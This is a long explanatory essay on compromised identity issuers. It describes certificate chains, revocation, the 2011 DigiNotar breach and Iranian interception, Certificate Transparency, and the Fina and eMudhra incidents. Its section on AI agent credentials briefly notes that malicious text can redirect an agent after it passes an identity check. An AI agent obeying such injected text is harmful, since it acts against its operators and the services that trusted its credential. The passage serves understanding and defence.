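# What happens when a central issuer of digital identity is compromised, from DigiNotar to AI agent credentials

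## How one issuer comes to vouch for everyone

A digital identity issuer is an organisation whose signed statements others accept as proof of who or what something is. Web browsers rely on certificate authorities (CAs) to identify the websites they reach, and workplace software relies on a login provider to identify the employees signing in. The relying party is the site, service or program that checks such a statement and decides whether to admit its holder. It usually has no other information about the person or machine at the other end and no practical way to get any, so it checks the issuer's signature.

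Trusting a common issuer lets strangers deal with each other across the internet. It also means that someone who controls the issuer doesn't need to break into the relying parties one by one, because they will all accept whatever the issuer signs.

### Signatures, certificates and chains

A digital signature depends on two mathematically linked keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. If a bank signs the message "pay Anna 100 euros" and someone changes 100 to 1,000 on the way, the check fails. A successful check proves that a holder of the private key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true or that the bank is still the only holder of the key.

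A certificate addresses the further question of whether the key was the bank's in the first place. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) is an internet standard under which a certificate ties a public key to a named subject, carries an expiry date and bears a CA's signature. An invented certificate might read, "This key belongs to shop.example until 1 March, signed, Northern CA." The shop can send the certificate to visitors itself, even over an insecure connection, because tampering would invalidate the signature.

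A browser starts out with only a limited number of CA keys, so most certificates reach it as part of a chain. Northern CA, an intermediate CA, signs the shop's certificate, and a larger "root" CA, whose key the browser already holds, signs Northern CA's. According to *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), the browser checks that a trusted root signed the intermediate CA's certificate, that the intermediate CA signed the website's, and that the certificate is still valid. It cannot repeat Northern CA's earlier check that the applicant controlled shop.example. The paper calls the resulting trust in CAs "unverifiable".

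### Trust lists, revocation and distrust

A relying party's trust list is the set of issuers whose signatures its software accepts. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) explains that browser makers decide which CAs belong on the list because few users could judge this themselves. Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) sets conditions for entry and reserves Google's right to act "at its sole discretion". Google Chrome's *Apply for Inclusion* also requires that a CA's benefit to Chrome's users exceed the risk of keeping it.

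Very few organisations make these decisions. *Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021) examined the 200 most common kinds of client software in a ten-minute sample of traffic at a large content-delivery network, and identified the trust lists used by 77% of them. The paper also looked at other popular systems and libraries, and found that nearly all the software took its list, directly or indirectly, from Apple, Microsoft or Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Google has since launched its own list for Chrome.

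A certificate authority (CA) can revoke a certificate, which cancels it before it expires. In the method that Cooper and colleagues describe, the CA regularly publishes a signed list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates, and relying parties check the latest copy. If the CA publishes weekly, a stolen certificate may keep working for up to a week after someone reports the theft. Online checks can shorten this delay, but relying parties then have to trust the service that answers them.

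Distrust removes an issuer from the trust list and so, in principle, invalidates everything it has issued. In practice, browsers often limit the disruption. When Chrome phases out a CA, it keeps accepting certificates issued up to a cut-off date until they expire, and rejects later ones by default. A CA can also leave the list without any break-in. In an incident report on Mozilla's public bug tracker (2026), the Spanish CA Firmaprofesional disclosed a rule breach that it could not repair. It said it would ask browsers to remove one of its root certificates from 19 October 2026, and accepted a Chrome cut-off of 30 September.

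Removal also takes time to spread. Ma and colleagues found that some systems that copy Mozilla's list lagged almost two years behind it. The copies could only mark a CA as trusted or not trusted, so the Linux distributions Debian and Ubuntu restored trust in Symantec CA certificates that Mozilla had partly distrusted.

### Login tokens and attestation reports

Certificates mostly identify websites. For people, the usual issuer is an identity provider, a service that logs users in and gives other services a signed token identifying each user. *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023), a widely used login standard, includes a sample token that names the issuer (server.example.com), the user (number 24400320) and the one service meant to receive it. The token expires 1,000 seconds (just under 17 minutes) after issue. The receiving service never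 receives the user's password. It checks the token's signature, intended recipient and expiry time, and lets the user in if all three are valid.

A token is much narrower than a website's certificate, which any visitor may rely on for months. This limits what a thief can do with one stolen token, but it does little to stop someone who can make the provider sign new ones, since each forgery can name a different user and service. The standard also doesn't tie the length of the login session to the token's expiry, so a forged token that works for a few minutes may open a session that lasts much longer.

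An attestation is a signed report of what hardware or software a machine is running, which someone checks against an approved version. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) mentions a bank whose systems might refuse to transact with any machine not known to be in a good state. In its example of a device starting up, code in read-only memory measures the next program to load (the bootloader), and the bootloader measures the core of the operating system before starting it. The device sends the signed measurements to a separate service, the verifier, which compares them with known good values and issues a result. The device can show that result to several relying parties, much as a traveller shows a passport.

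The manufacturer vouches that the device's signing key sits inside genuine hardware, and the verifier vouches that the device's measurements are acceptable. The bank depends on both. Birkholz and colleagues state that their basic model assumes nobody has compromised the verifier. They suggest that a cautious relying party could demand an attestation from the verifier too, but the bank or another party must then judge that report.

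### Agent credentials and the gated agent web

An agent credential applies the same idea to AI agents, programs built on AI models that carry out tasks such as buying goods or querying other services. It is a signed proof that a request comes from a particular agent or its operator. A relying party might look up the key in an agent registry, a list of recognised agents and where to find their keys. Several competing protocols now offer formats for this. A gated agent web would be an internet on which services refuse agents without an accepted credential. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) already lists "two-tiered web risk" among the limitations of the OpenID Foundation's proposals for agents. It also stresses how little a valid credential establishes. The same model can respond differently to the same input, operators can run many copies of it at once, and malicious text can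 redirect an agent moments after it passes the check. Even an honest issuer with perfect security can tell a service only who is asking, so the service needs other ways to control what the agent does next.

### Four ways to lose an issuer

The term "compromised issuer" covers at least four kinds of event, which call for different repairs.

An attacker who copies the issuer's private key can sign anything, anywhere, without touching the issuer's systems again. The issuer's records show nothing unusual, so it cannot list the forgeries and revoke them one by one. In the 2008 standard's security chapter, Cooper and colleagues warn that such a theft "may have a catastrophic effect" and that the thief can forge revocation lists as well as certificates. Once someone detects the theft, the standard requires revocation of every certificate issued to the compromised CA, which also cuts off its honest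 customers. Cooper and colleagues advise CAs to keep keys in tamper-resistant hardware and to divide sensitive duties among several people.

In **false signing**, an attacker gets the issuer to sign false statements with its own key, without stealing the key. An intruder may take over the computer that sends requests to the signing hardware, or deceive the staff or software that check applicants. Tamper-resistant hardware is little help, because it signs whatever an authorised system submits. In 2011 an attacker who had broken into the Dutch CA DigiNotar issued a rogue certificate, one with a valid signature that the named party never requested, for Google's main domain. Someone then used it to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. If the issuer's logs survive, it has at least some chance of finding and revoking what it signed.

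**Capture** occurs when somebody gains lasting control over the issuer's decisions, whether a new owner, a government, or an intruder nobody manages to remove. The signatures are valid, and the paperwork may be in order. The issuer will not revoke its false statements if the people in control want them to stand, so the main remedy is for outsiders to stop trusting it. Control can change hands secretly. The CA WoSign acquired another CA, StartCom, without disclosing it, and Mozilla later uncovered the ownership. *TrustBase* (2016) cites evidence that government institutions coerced CAs into supplying certificates for surveillance. Pressure may instead fall on the trust list. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* records the criticism that an EU rule obliging browsers to include certain issuers would replace the security expertise of browser companies. An amendment was supposed to protect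 the browsers' freedom to keep the web secure.

In a **lock-out**, nobody forges anything, but honest holders can no longer prove who they are. The issuer may go offline or destroy its key by accident. Birkholz and colleagues list an unreachable verifier among the ways attestation can fail, and a CA that loses its key cannot publish revocation lists or switch to a new key in the normal way. Cooper and colleagues recommend secure backups for this reason, although every backup is one more copy that could be stolen. Distrusting an issuer in response to any of the other three failures also locks out its honest holders, and the more people depend on an issuer, the harder it is to remove.

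### The arithmetic of three layouts

The damage from one failure depends on how many issuers there are and what each is allowed to sign for. An issuer fails when an attacker can obtain false statements from it. Let *p* be the chance that a given issuer fails in a given year. The figures below assume an illustrative value of 0.1% for *p*, not a measured rate.

With a single issuer for everything, the chance of a failure is simply *p*, and a failure exposes every name.

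If *n* issuers are each trusted for every name, an attacker needs to compromise only one of them. Each issuer has a 1 − *p* chance of getting through the year safely, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 100 issuers at 0.1% each, that is about 9.5% a year and 63% over ten years, compared with 1% for a single issuer over the same ten years. The loss is still total, because the failed issuer could sign for any name.

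In the remaining layout, each of the *n* issuers is allowed to sign only for its own share of the names. The chance that at least one fails is still 9.5%, but a single failure exposes only about 1/*n* of the names, or 1% here.

| Layout (*p* = 0.1%, *n* = 100) | Chance of at least one failure in a year | Names exposed by one failure | Average share of names exposed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One issuer for everything | 0.1% | All | 0.1% |
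| Many issuers, each trusted for every name | 9.5% | All | 9.5% |
| Many issuers, each limited to its own names | 9.5% | About 1% | 0.1% |

Dividing the names among many issuers replaces a rare disaster with smaller, more frequent ones. The average loss is no lower than with a single issuer, but the trade is usually worthwhile because people can recover from the loss of 1% of names while the rest of the system keeps running.

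The web mostly uses the middle layout. *An Empirical Survey on the Early Adoption of DNS Certification Authority Authorization* (2018) counts hundreds of equally trusted CAs, any of which can in principle sign for any domain. *TrustBase* repeats an earlier finding of more than 1,800. SSL Insights' *Chrome Root Store Policy v1.6* attributes to Google a February 2025 figure of over 2,300 CA certificates that Chrome trusts directly or through a chain, about half of which issue website certificates. None of these totals can simply be used as *n* in the formula, because one company may hold many CA certificates and lose them all in one break-in.

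Engineers tried to limit which names each CA could certify. A 1993 standard for secure email let a CA certify only names beneath its own, so a company's CA could vouch only for the company's staff, and software could check the rule automatically. The standard still placed one root authority above all the others. The 2008 standard made such limits optional. *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) cites a finding that Firefox was the only major browser to check them, and describes a loophole that could let a dishonest CA evade them anyway.

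The middle layout has one advantage that the table leaves out because it counts only false statements. If an issuer shuts down or loses its place on the trust list, its customers can switch to any of the others. With a single issuer, customers have no alternative, and where names are divided, the lost issuer's customers have none until relying parties change their rules.

The formula assumes, unrealistically, that issuers fail independently and are all equally likely to fail. If just one of the 100 is careless, with a 5% yearly chance of failure, the total rises from 9.5% to about 14%, and attackers will look for that one. Issuers may also run the same software or buy the same signing hardware, so a single flaw could compromise many of them at once. If all 100 always failed together, the yearly chance of a failure would drop back to 0.1%, but dividing the names among them would protect nobody,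 because every name would be exposed at once. In all three layouts, one issuer's signature is also enough; a system that required several issuers to agree would need a different calculation.

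## The DigiNotar breach of 2011

Before 2011, the Dutch government relied largely on auditors to judge whether certificate authorities were secure. The government review *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* found that all the state bodies involved relied on the accredited auditor, had made no risk analysis and lacked a good overview of the government certificates in use. PricewaterhouseCoopers had audited DigiNotar, and another firm regularly tested its defences with simulated attacks. OPTA, the Dutch telecoms regulator, supervised the certificates that DigiNotar issued for legally binding signatures but not its website certificates, according to ACM's *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar*. Even after the breach, the government's written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, cited a yearly audit of the requirements for its own certificates.

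In March 2011, an intruder obtained rogue certificates from another CA, Comodo, and someone claiming to be an independent Iranian hacker took responsibility. Less than four months later, an intruder at DigiNotar left a script on a CA server with a personal message and the Farsi phrase "Janam Fadaye Rahbar", which supposedly means "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader". Investigators had found the same phrase after the Comodo breach. This suggests that the same person or group breached both CAs, although someone else could easily have copied the phrase.

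### From the web servers to the signing servers

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a notaries' joint venture, and by 2011 it belonged to the American company Vasco Data Security International. It sold ordinary website certificates under its own brand. It also issued qualified certificates, which gave electronic signatures the legal force of handwritten ones, and PKIoverheid certificates for government services. The PKIoverheid certificates came under a root belonging to the Dutch state, so a browser could reject DigiNotar's own root and still accept them.

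Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that DigiNotar called in on 30 August 2011, reconstructed the breach from about 400 disk images of 265 systems. *Black Tulip*, its final report (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), describes DigiNotar's elaborate physical security. The CA servers stood in a room behind several doors, the last of which required a hand scan and a PIN code. Two people had to approve a certificate request before the software passed it on for signing. The network had 24 segments, and nobody could reach the one with the CA servers directly from the internet. But the firewall between the segments had 156 rules, many of which made exceptions.

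On 17 June 2011 the intruder broke into two public web servers that ran an outdated website program with known security holes, and used small scripts to turn them into a drop point for files. One server also held a database password in a configuration file, which the intruder appears to have used the same day to enter a server on the office network. On 1 July the intruder reached the segment with the CA servers, by a route that Fox-IT could not fully establish. The intruder then used custom-built tunnels to send remote-desktop traffic through a port normally used for encrypted web pages, which allowed remote control of a CA server through its graphical desktop.

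*DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), Fox-IT's interim report, found that all the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator's name and password gave access to them all. The password was weak. The servers Fox-IT examined had no antivirus software, and the most critical ones contained malicious programs that such software can normally detect.

The intruder needed another nine days to get the servers to sign certificates. He or she experimented with the CA software, crashed part of it early on a Saturday, and wrote scripts in a language that few people outside the industry would know. The first known signing attempts, on 2 July, failed. At 13:05 on 10 July, a server issued the first rogue certificate, which covered every address directly under google.com. By midnight, two servers had issued 283 rogue certificates. Another 124 followed on 18 July and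 124 more on 20 July.

### Why the key hardware did not help

DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, a device that stores keys and computes signatures internally, so that the keys never leave it in readable form. To activate a key, an authorised employee inserted a smartcard and entered a PIN code. The module would then sign whatever the CA server submitted, because it could not distinguish a request that two employees had approved from one that an intruder had typed in. The intruder therefore obtained false signatures without stealing the keys.

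Hoogstraaten and colleagues inferred from the logs of six of the eight CA servers that many of the keys were active around the clock. The logs showed the software automatically producing revocation lists, which are meant to protect relying parties from bad certificates. A CA has to sign each list with its key, so the keys had to stay active, which also made them available to the intruder.

Fox-IT could rule out misuse of only one of DigiNotar's certificate authorities, the one that issued certificates for card payments in shops. The intruder had taken over that authority's server too, but its smartcard had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion. DigiNotar had no records of when staff had inserted or removed the other smartcards, and the hardware security module had lost its own logs when someone switched it off.

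The card-payment authority shows that the hardware can protect a key while the key is inactive. That suits an authority that rarely signs, but a CA that serves customers automatically all day has to keep some key active, and the security of that key depends on every computer allowed to request signatures from it.

### Why nobody could list the damage

DigiNotar found the breach on 19 July, partly by luck. An automated test that compared issued certificates with office records had stopped working. When staff restored it, it flagged certificates for which no order existed. DigiNotar revoked 128 certificates that day, another 129 on 21 July and 75 more on 27 July. It hired outside investigators and, by the end of the month, believed it had contained the incident. It did not immediately inform its customers or the authorities. *Operation Black Tulip*, a report by the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA,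 lists this failure first among the problems it identifies.

The Google certificate, which did the most harm, was not among these 332. The intruder had deleted records from the CA databases, and the certificate's serial number survived only in a deleted file that Fox-IT later recovered. When a user published the certificate at the end of August, DigiNotar's staff couldn't find it in their software. To revoke it, they had to create a second certificate with the same serial number and revoke that one.

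The CA servers kept their logs on their own disks, where the intruder had full administrator rights. The log of the main public server has a gap of about six and a half hours after the first night of signing. On the server for government and qualified certificates, logging stopped for about eight hours on 2 July. The logs could therefore provide clues to misuse at best, and could not rule it out.

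Fox-IT counted 531 rogue certificates in what remained of the logs. It recognised them by their conspicuous names, which included Skype, Facebook, the CIA, Mossad and the download site for Firefox add-ons. A rogue certificate in the name of an obscure Dutch company might well have escaped notice. The 531 included 187 in the names of root CAs, but none of the rogue certificates that Fox-IT recovered could sign further certificates.

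Investigators also couldn't match all the records. The logs contained names but not the serial numbers needed for revocation. For 198 of the 531 certificates, investigators found neither the certificate nor its serial number. They also found 236 serial numbers, spread over four servers, that matched no known certificate. Of these, 203 came from the main public server and only two from the server for government and qualified certificates, but those two were enough to cast doubt on the state's own certificates. Software errors or abandoned requests could explain some of the unmatched numbers, but the figure of 531 is still a minimum.

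Fox-IT also raised the possibility that the CA software could have produced a near-copy of a legitimate certificate, with the same serial number and dates but a different key. If so, even the certificates that DigiNotar had issued before the break-in would have been unsafe to keep. Given the state of DigiNotar's records, the only defensible option was to revoke everything, as the 2008 standard required.

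Because nobody could list the fraudulent certificates, Fox-IT advised DigiNotar to use a list of legitimate ones. From 1 September, the company's online status service returned "revoked" for any serial number missing from its office records. Until then it had followed standard practice and treated unknown numbers as valid. Browsers checking the rogue Google certificate had received the response "good" 654,313 times.

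### The interception of Google traffic

A rogue certificate is of little use unless victims also connect to the attacker's server. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the attacker had most likely "poisoned" local caches of the domain name system (DNS). Internet providers run DNS servers that look up the numerical address of a site such as google.com and store it for a while. An attacker who floods such a server with forged answers can get it to store a false address, which sends its users to the attacker's machine until the entry expires. The number of victims repeatedly rose and dropped sharply, which fits entries that keep expiring. DNS poisoning also fits the fact that users of foreign privacy services were among the victims. Fox-IT could not settle the question without detailed knowledge of Iran's network.

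At the false address, the user's browser received the rogue certificate, found a valid signature from a trusted CA and showed no warning. The attacker could read email and collect passwords, or take the cookie that keeps a user logged in and use it to open the mailbox later. With access to someone's email, the attacker could also reset that person's Facebook or Twitter password. Fox-IT concluded that all this was possible, but it had no data from Google on what the attacker did with the accounts.

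Large-scale interception started on 4 August and continued until DigiNotar revoked the certificate on the evening of 29 August. In that time, browsers at 298,140 IP addresses sent requests to DigiNotar to check whether the certificate was valid. This count is the best available measure of the attack's size, but only a rough guide to the number of people affected, because a whole office may share one address and one person may use several. It also leaves out users of old browsers such as Internet Explorer 6, which didn't make this check.

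By any of the reported figures, the attack was aimed almost entirely at people in Iran, though the exact figures differ. The final report's summary places 95% of the addresses in Iran, but the detailed chapter applies that percentage to requests (634,665 of 665,974). That chapter mentions only about 6,000 addresses outside the country, or 2% of the total, and Prins had earlier put the Iranian share of addresses at over 99%. Most of the foreign addresses that Fox-IT sampled belonged to privacy services and other relays.

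The attack came to light because Google made both the targeted website and the Chrome browser. Chrome had an extra built-in check for Google's own certificates, known as certificate pinning, and blocked the page. An Iranian user posted the warning on a Google help forum on 27 or 28 August (official accounts differ). A browser that made only the standard checks would have accepted the certificate, so attacks on other sites may have gone unnoticed. DigiNotar's status service had also returned "good" for eight other serial numbers that nobody could match to a certificate, with between 1 and 231 requests for each. Fox-IT considered small-scale interception or testing by the attacker as possible explanations.

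Several traces lead to Iran. The intruder once connected to DigiNotar without the usual relay and corrected the mistake within seconds, but the log had recorded the address of an Iranian internet subscriber. Someone had also used that address to test a rogue Yahoo certificate. A user of the text-sharing site Pastebin called "ComodoHacker" also published a program signed with the rogue Google certificate. Signing it required the matching private key, so this user had either carried out the break-in or obtained the key from whoever did. Fox-IT gave the addresses to the police. Its public report names no suspect and does not establish whether the person who broke in also ran the interception.

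### A government that depended on the issuer

The Dutch government learned of the problem on 29 August from its German counterpart. *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, the Dutch justice inspectorate's evaluation of the government's crisis response, follows the next two weeks day by day. In a conference call on 30 August, DigiNotar told officials that the breach affected only its own-brand certificates. On 31 August an official said that DigiD, the login citizens use for government services, was safe because the state's certificates followed a separate procedure. A member of the Dutch lower house later read this statement out in a debate and asked how the official could have missed the warning signs.

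On the afternoon of 2 September, Fox-IT reported that it could no longer rule out rogue government certificates. Government certificates secured DigiD, vehicle registration and the land registry, and DigiNotar also served the tax administration. Much of the traffic ran between computers with no person involved. A person may choose to continue past a browser warning, but a server that rejects a certificate normally stops exchanging data.

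That evening the government chose to abandon DigiNotar and try to save the other CAs under the Dutch state's root. Officials feared that browser makers and other software companies would otherwise reject every certificate under that root, including those from CAs that nobody had attacked.

After a call with Vasco's board, the state took over DigiNotar's operations. The interior minister announced this at a press conference on the night of 2 to 3 September and said that he could not guarantee the reliability of government websites. The state's representative ran the company under a power of attorney, to keep revocation and record-keeping going and issue a few certificates where necessary while customers moved to other CAs. SCL's *The DigiNotar Case*, a legal analysis, argues that essential steps, including the takeover and the talks with Microsoft, lacked a legal foundation. The takeover was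 possible because Vasco consented, and a government could not count on every owner to do so.

Browser makers blocked DigiNotar's certificates in stages. On 31 August, Chrome blocked the serial numbers of known rogue certificates. Others at first blocked only DigiNotar's non-government authority, according to Securelist, the blog of the security company Kaspersky. Most browser makers that had not already dropped DigiNotar did so after the Dutch announcement on 3 September.

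Microsoft intended to block all DigiNotar certificates in Windows on 6 September. At a crisis meeting on 4 September, Dutch officials said that the government would lose credibility if it called the certificates safe and Microsoft then blocked them, but that calling them unsafe might itself do damage. They decided to ask Microsoft for a delay so that public services could keep running. According to Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie, Microsoft hesitated because it did not want to lag behind competitors that were already protecting their users. It agreed to make the update optional in the Netherlands until 13 September, but refused to issue a joint press release because that might suggest that a government was steering its security decisions. Dutch Windows users who did not install the update therefore continued to trust DigiNotar certificates for another week.

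Some organisations still needed more time and blocked the update by hand, the cabinet told the Tweede Kamer. Lawyers, who still had about 13,000 certificates to replace, went back to exchanging documents with the courts on paper. Seven teams of specialists stood by to help municipalities, some of which did not have their systems in order. The inspectorate judged the crisis response effective, although the team at its centre did not appear in any plan and the government had not yet formally adopted its plan for IT emergencies. Its evaluation did not cover the causes of the breach.

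OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. The qualified and government certificates remained valid until 28 September, and most of the others until 1 November. Certificates used by the tax administration stayed valid after that date because it had taken extra precautions and accepted the remaining risk. The interior ministry put the cost of new certificates at €8.7 million, according to Softpedia's *Dutch Interior Ministry Wants $11.3 Million (€8.7 Million) from DigiNotar* (2012), which describes the bankrupt company as unlikely to be able to pay.

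### What the Safety Board found

The Dutch Safety Board, which investigates the causes of disasters and accidents, looked beyond the company to how government protects its digital communication with citizens (*Investigation Diginotar*). The full report appeared in June 2012 under a title about why digital safety so rarely reaches the boardroom. According to the trade publication Computable, the Board held the heads of public bodies directly responsible for secure data traffic and found them much too remote from the problem. Public bodies had not anticipated that a certificate provider might become unreliable, and they took months to replace their certificates.

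The Board wanted administrators to learn about digital security and to account for it. It also called for recovery plans, a culture of reporting incidents, and supervisors who checked whether CAs actually followed the rules. In Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op het onderzoeksrapport van de Onderzoeksraad voor de Veiligheid* (2012), the interior minister promised a two-year task force on awareness and put off new legislation on administrators' duties until the task force had produced results. A separate law would make it compulsory to report serious incidents. OPTA had received more staff and was visiting each CA it supervised at least once a year. The body that managed the government certificates would itself commission the annual simulated attacks on its suppliers.

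These repairs were sensible, but they mostly concerned government and qualified certificates, for which Fox-IT never proved any misuse. The documented harm came from a website certificate, a type OPTA did not supervise. Stricter Dutch inspections also could not prevent a CA in another country from issuing a certificate for google.com. Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) already questioned whether the system as a whole could be trusted. SCL did not expect a proposed EU regulation to solve the problem either, because it would mainly extend the existing rules for qualified certificates to website certificates.

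### Bad management and bad design

Much of what happened was specific to DigiNotar, which was badly run. Updating its web servers, choosing a better password and sending its logs to a separate machine would each have made the intruder's work harder or the damage easier to measure. Prompt disclosure in July might also have protected many Iranian users, since the mass interception began only on 4 August, 16 days after DigiNotar found the first rogue certificates. Because its records were incomplete, the full extent of the breach could not be determined.

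A better-run certificate authority than DigiNotar would have been harder to break into, but browsers would have accepted its signature on a Google certificate just as readily. The Comodo breach a few months earlier also makes it hard to treat DigiNotar as an exception.

Website owners had no general way to learn that a CA had issued a certificate in their name. Google learned of this one through a check its browser made for Google's own sites, and most organisations had nothing comparable. Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs, later addressed this gap.

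The online status check was also flawed because the browser relied on the compromised issuer to confirm that the issuer's own certificate was good. DigiNotar's switch to a list of known certificates fixed one weakness, but only because someone had detected the intruder and the office records seemed reliable. An intruder who also controlled those records could have added the rogue certificates to the list.

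Removing trust in all DigiNotar certificates was the only complete remedy, and it mainly affected people who had done nothing wrong. The databases of the eight CA servers held about 124,000 certificates, including expired and test ones, of which Fox-IT could identify 531 as rogue. Better logs might have allowed a narrower response. Without them, the Dutch state had to abandon an issuer its own services relied on, and it needed a foreign software company's permission to do so gradually.

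## How browsers rebuilt trust in certificate authorities, 2011 to 2026

Stricter supervision in the Netherlands could not protect anyone from a careless certificate authority (CA) abroad, so the most far-reaching fixes came from browser makers, who decide which CAs their browsers trust. In the fifteen years after DigiNotar, they required CAs to publish the certificates they sign, replaced a revocation check that failed when users needed it, shortened certificate lifetimes and stopped trusting several CAs. They did not change the basic design, in which almost any trusted CA can sign a certificate for any website.

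### How Certificate Transparency works

The DigiNotar breach prompted engineers at Google to design Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public logs that record the certificates CAs issue. Several independent organisations run these logs, and anyone can search them.

When the owner of shop.example orders a certificate, the CA first sends a draft to two or more logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to adding the certificate within a fixed period, usually 24 hours. The CA copies the timestamps into the certificate, signs it and delivers it to the owner. A visitor's browser checks the CA's signature as before, then checks that the timestamps come from logs the browser's maker recognises. Chrome has rejected new certificates without these timestamps since 2018, and Firefox since 2025.

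Outsiders need a way to check whether a log's operator has kept its promise, so logs use a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses any number of records into one short value. The tree relies on a hash function, which turns any input into a value of fixed length. In practice, nobody can find two inputs that produce the same value. The log hashes every certificate, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one value is left, which it signs and publishes.

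A toy version combines two numbers *x* and *y* by computing 2*x* + 3*y* and keeping the last two digits. In this example, a log holds four certificates, A, B, C and D, with the values 11, 42, 7 and 63.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combine A and B | 2 × 11 + 3 × 42 = 148 | 48 |
| Combine C and D | 2 × 7 + 3 × 63 = 203 | 03 |
| Combine the two pairs | 2 × 48 + 3 × 3 = 105 | 05 |

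The log publishes the top value, 05. To confirm that the log contains certificate C, someone who holds it needs only two more numbers, 63 (the value of D) and 48 (the value of the other pair). Combining C's value, 7, with 63 gives 03, and combining 48 with 03 gives 05, which matches the published value. If the log had put another certificate with the value 20 in C's place, the top value would have been 83 and the check would have failed.

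These proofs stay short because doubling the size of the log adds only one number to each proof. A proof for a log of four certificates contains two numbers, and one for a log of a billion contains about 30, which take up less than a kilobyte with a real hash function. A related proof shows that today's tree still contains everything in yesterday's, so an operator who deletes an awkward entry risks being caught.

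Browsers normally accept a log's signed promise to add a certificate without checking that the certificate was added. Requesting proof on every visit would be slow and would reveal to the log's operator which sites the user opens. A dishonest operator could therefore sign a timestamp and never add the certificate, or show different trees to different people until somebody compared them. Requiring timestamps from more than one log makes this harder. To get a rogue certificate past such a browser and keep it secret, an attacker has to corrupt several organisations, whereas one was enough before 2011.

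CT makes certificates visible to the domain's owner, who is best able to recognise a false one. It does not stop a CA from signing a false certificate, and the logs do not check whether the applicant controls the domain. A false certificate works like any other until the owner, or a monitoring service acting for the owner, finds it among the new log entries and complains.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

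A case from September 2025 tested how well owners watch the logs. The internet company Cloudflare runs a public service at 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites for millions of devices. Some of those devices check a certificate for 1.1.1.1 before connecting over an encrypted channel. Anyone who impersonated the service could see which sites a user looks up and send the user to false addresses.

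Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without permission between 18 February 2024 and 26 August 2025. Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems. It also said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack, but it has no reliable way to detect interception close to the user.

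All twelve certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare missed them for more than 18 months. It was unusually well placed to notice them because it operates CT logs and runs a service that warns customers about unexpected certificates. That service did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare also owns so many domains that its staff could not keep up with the alerts by hand, and it had not switched alerts on for all of them because they were so noisy.

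Fina had revoked nine of the twelve certificates before anyone complained publicly, five of them within about half an hour of issue. This suggests somebody at Fina kept noticing the mistakes but did not prevent more. One of the remaining three had been valid for more than three months by the time Fina revoked it.

The warnings came from outsiders. A post on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025 flagged a possible false certificate, and Cloudflare's staff misjudged two private reports over the next two days. They began investigating on 3 September, after a message to a public mailing list. Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, also reported the certificates to Mozilla's list that day and noted that three were still valid. Microsoft blocked them about nine hours after Cloudflare's warning, and Fina revoked them the next morning.

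The harm was limited mainly because few relying parties trusted Fina. Microsoft's trust list included it, but those of Apple, Android, Chrome and Mozilla did not. Cloudflare called the detection lucky, because most programs that use a service like 1.1.1.1 do not require CT timestamps. Fina submitted its certificates to the logs anyway, but an attacker targeting those programs would have had no reason to.

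### From online checks to pushed lists

Finding a rogue certificate helps only if relying parties then reject it. For years, browsers used a CA's online status service to check whether a certificate was still valid, but opened the page anyway if the service didn't respond. They did this because status services sometimes fail, and hotel wifi may block everything except its login page until the guest signs in. If browsers had required a response, an outage at one CA would have made all its customers' websites unreachable.

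But an attacker who can intercept a user's connection to a website can usually also block the query to the certificate status service, so the check failed during an attack. Adam Langley, then a Google engineer, compared it in 2012 to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. The queries also slowed browsing and revealed to CAs which sites people visited.

Browser makers now collect revocations themselves and send them to browsers in the background, so an attacker has no query to block when someone visits a site. Google started this for Chrome in 2012 with a short list for serious cases. Mozilla followed in 2015 with a list of revoked CA certificates, and later added a compressed list that also covers ordinary websites. Mozilla uses the CT logs to find out which certificates this compressed list has to cover. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA and the largest by number of certificates, shut down its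 online status service in August 2025.

In October 2026 the pushed lists faced a serious test. The Indian CA eMudhra had generated eight private keys that anyone could work out. A private key of this type should be a random number with roughly 10^115 possible values (Helme, 2026, *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*). Software derives the public key by adding a fixed point on a curve to itself that many times. Reversing the calculation is impractical when the number is enormous, but all eight of these were below 256, and one was 4. Helme recovered them on a laptop in less than a second.

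The result was the same as if someone had copied the keys, but nobody had to break in. The certificates had been public since April 2025 and passed every structural check. According to Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, eMudhra blamed one flawed step in the procedure for creating keys. The company said that two independent audits had missed the flaw; auditors had also vouched for DigiNotar.

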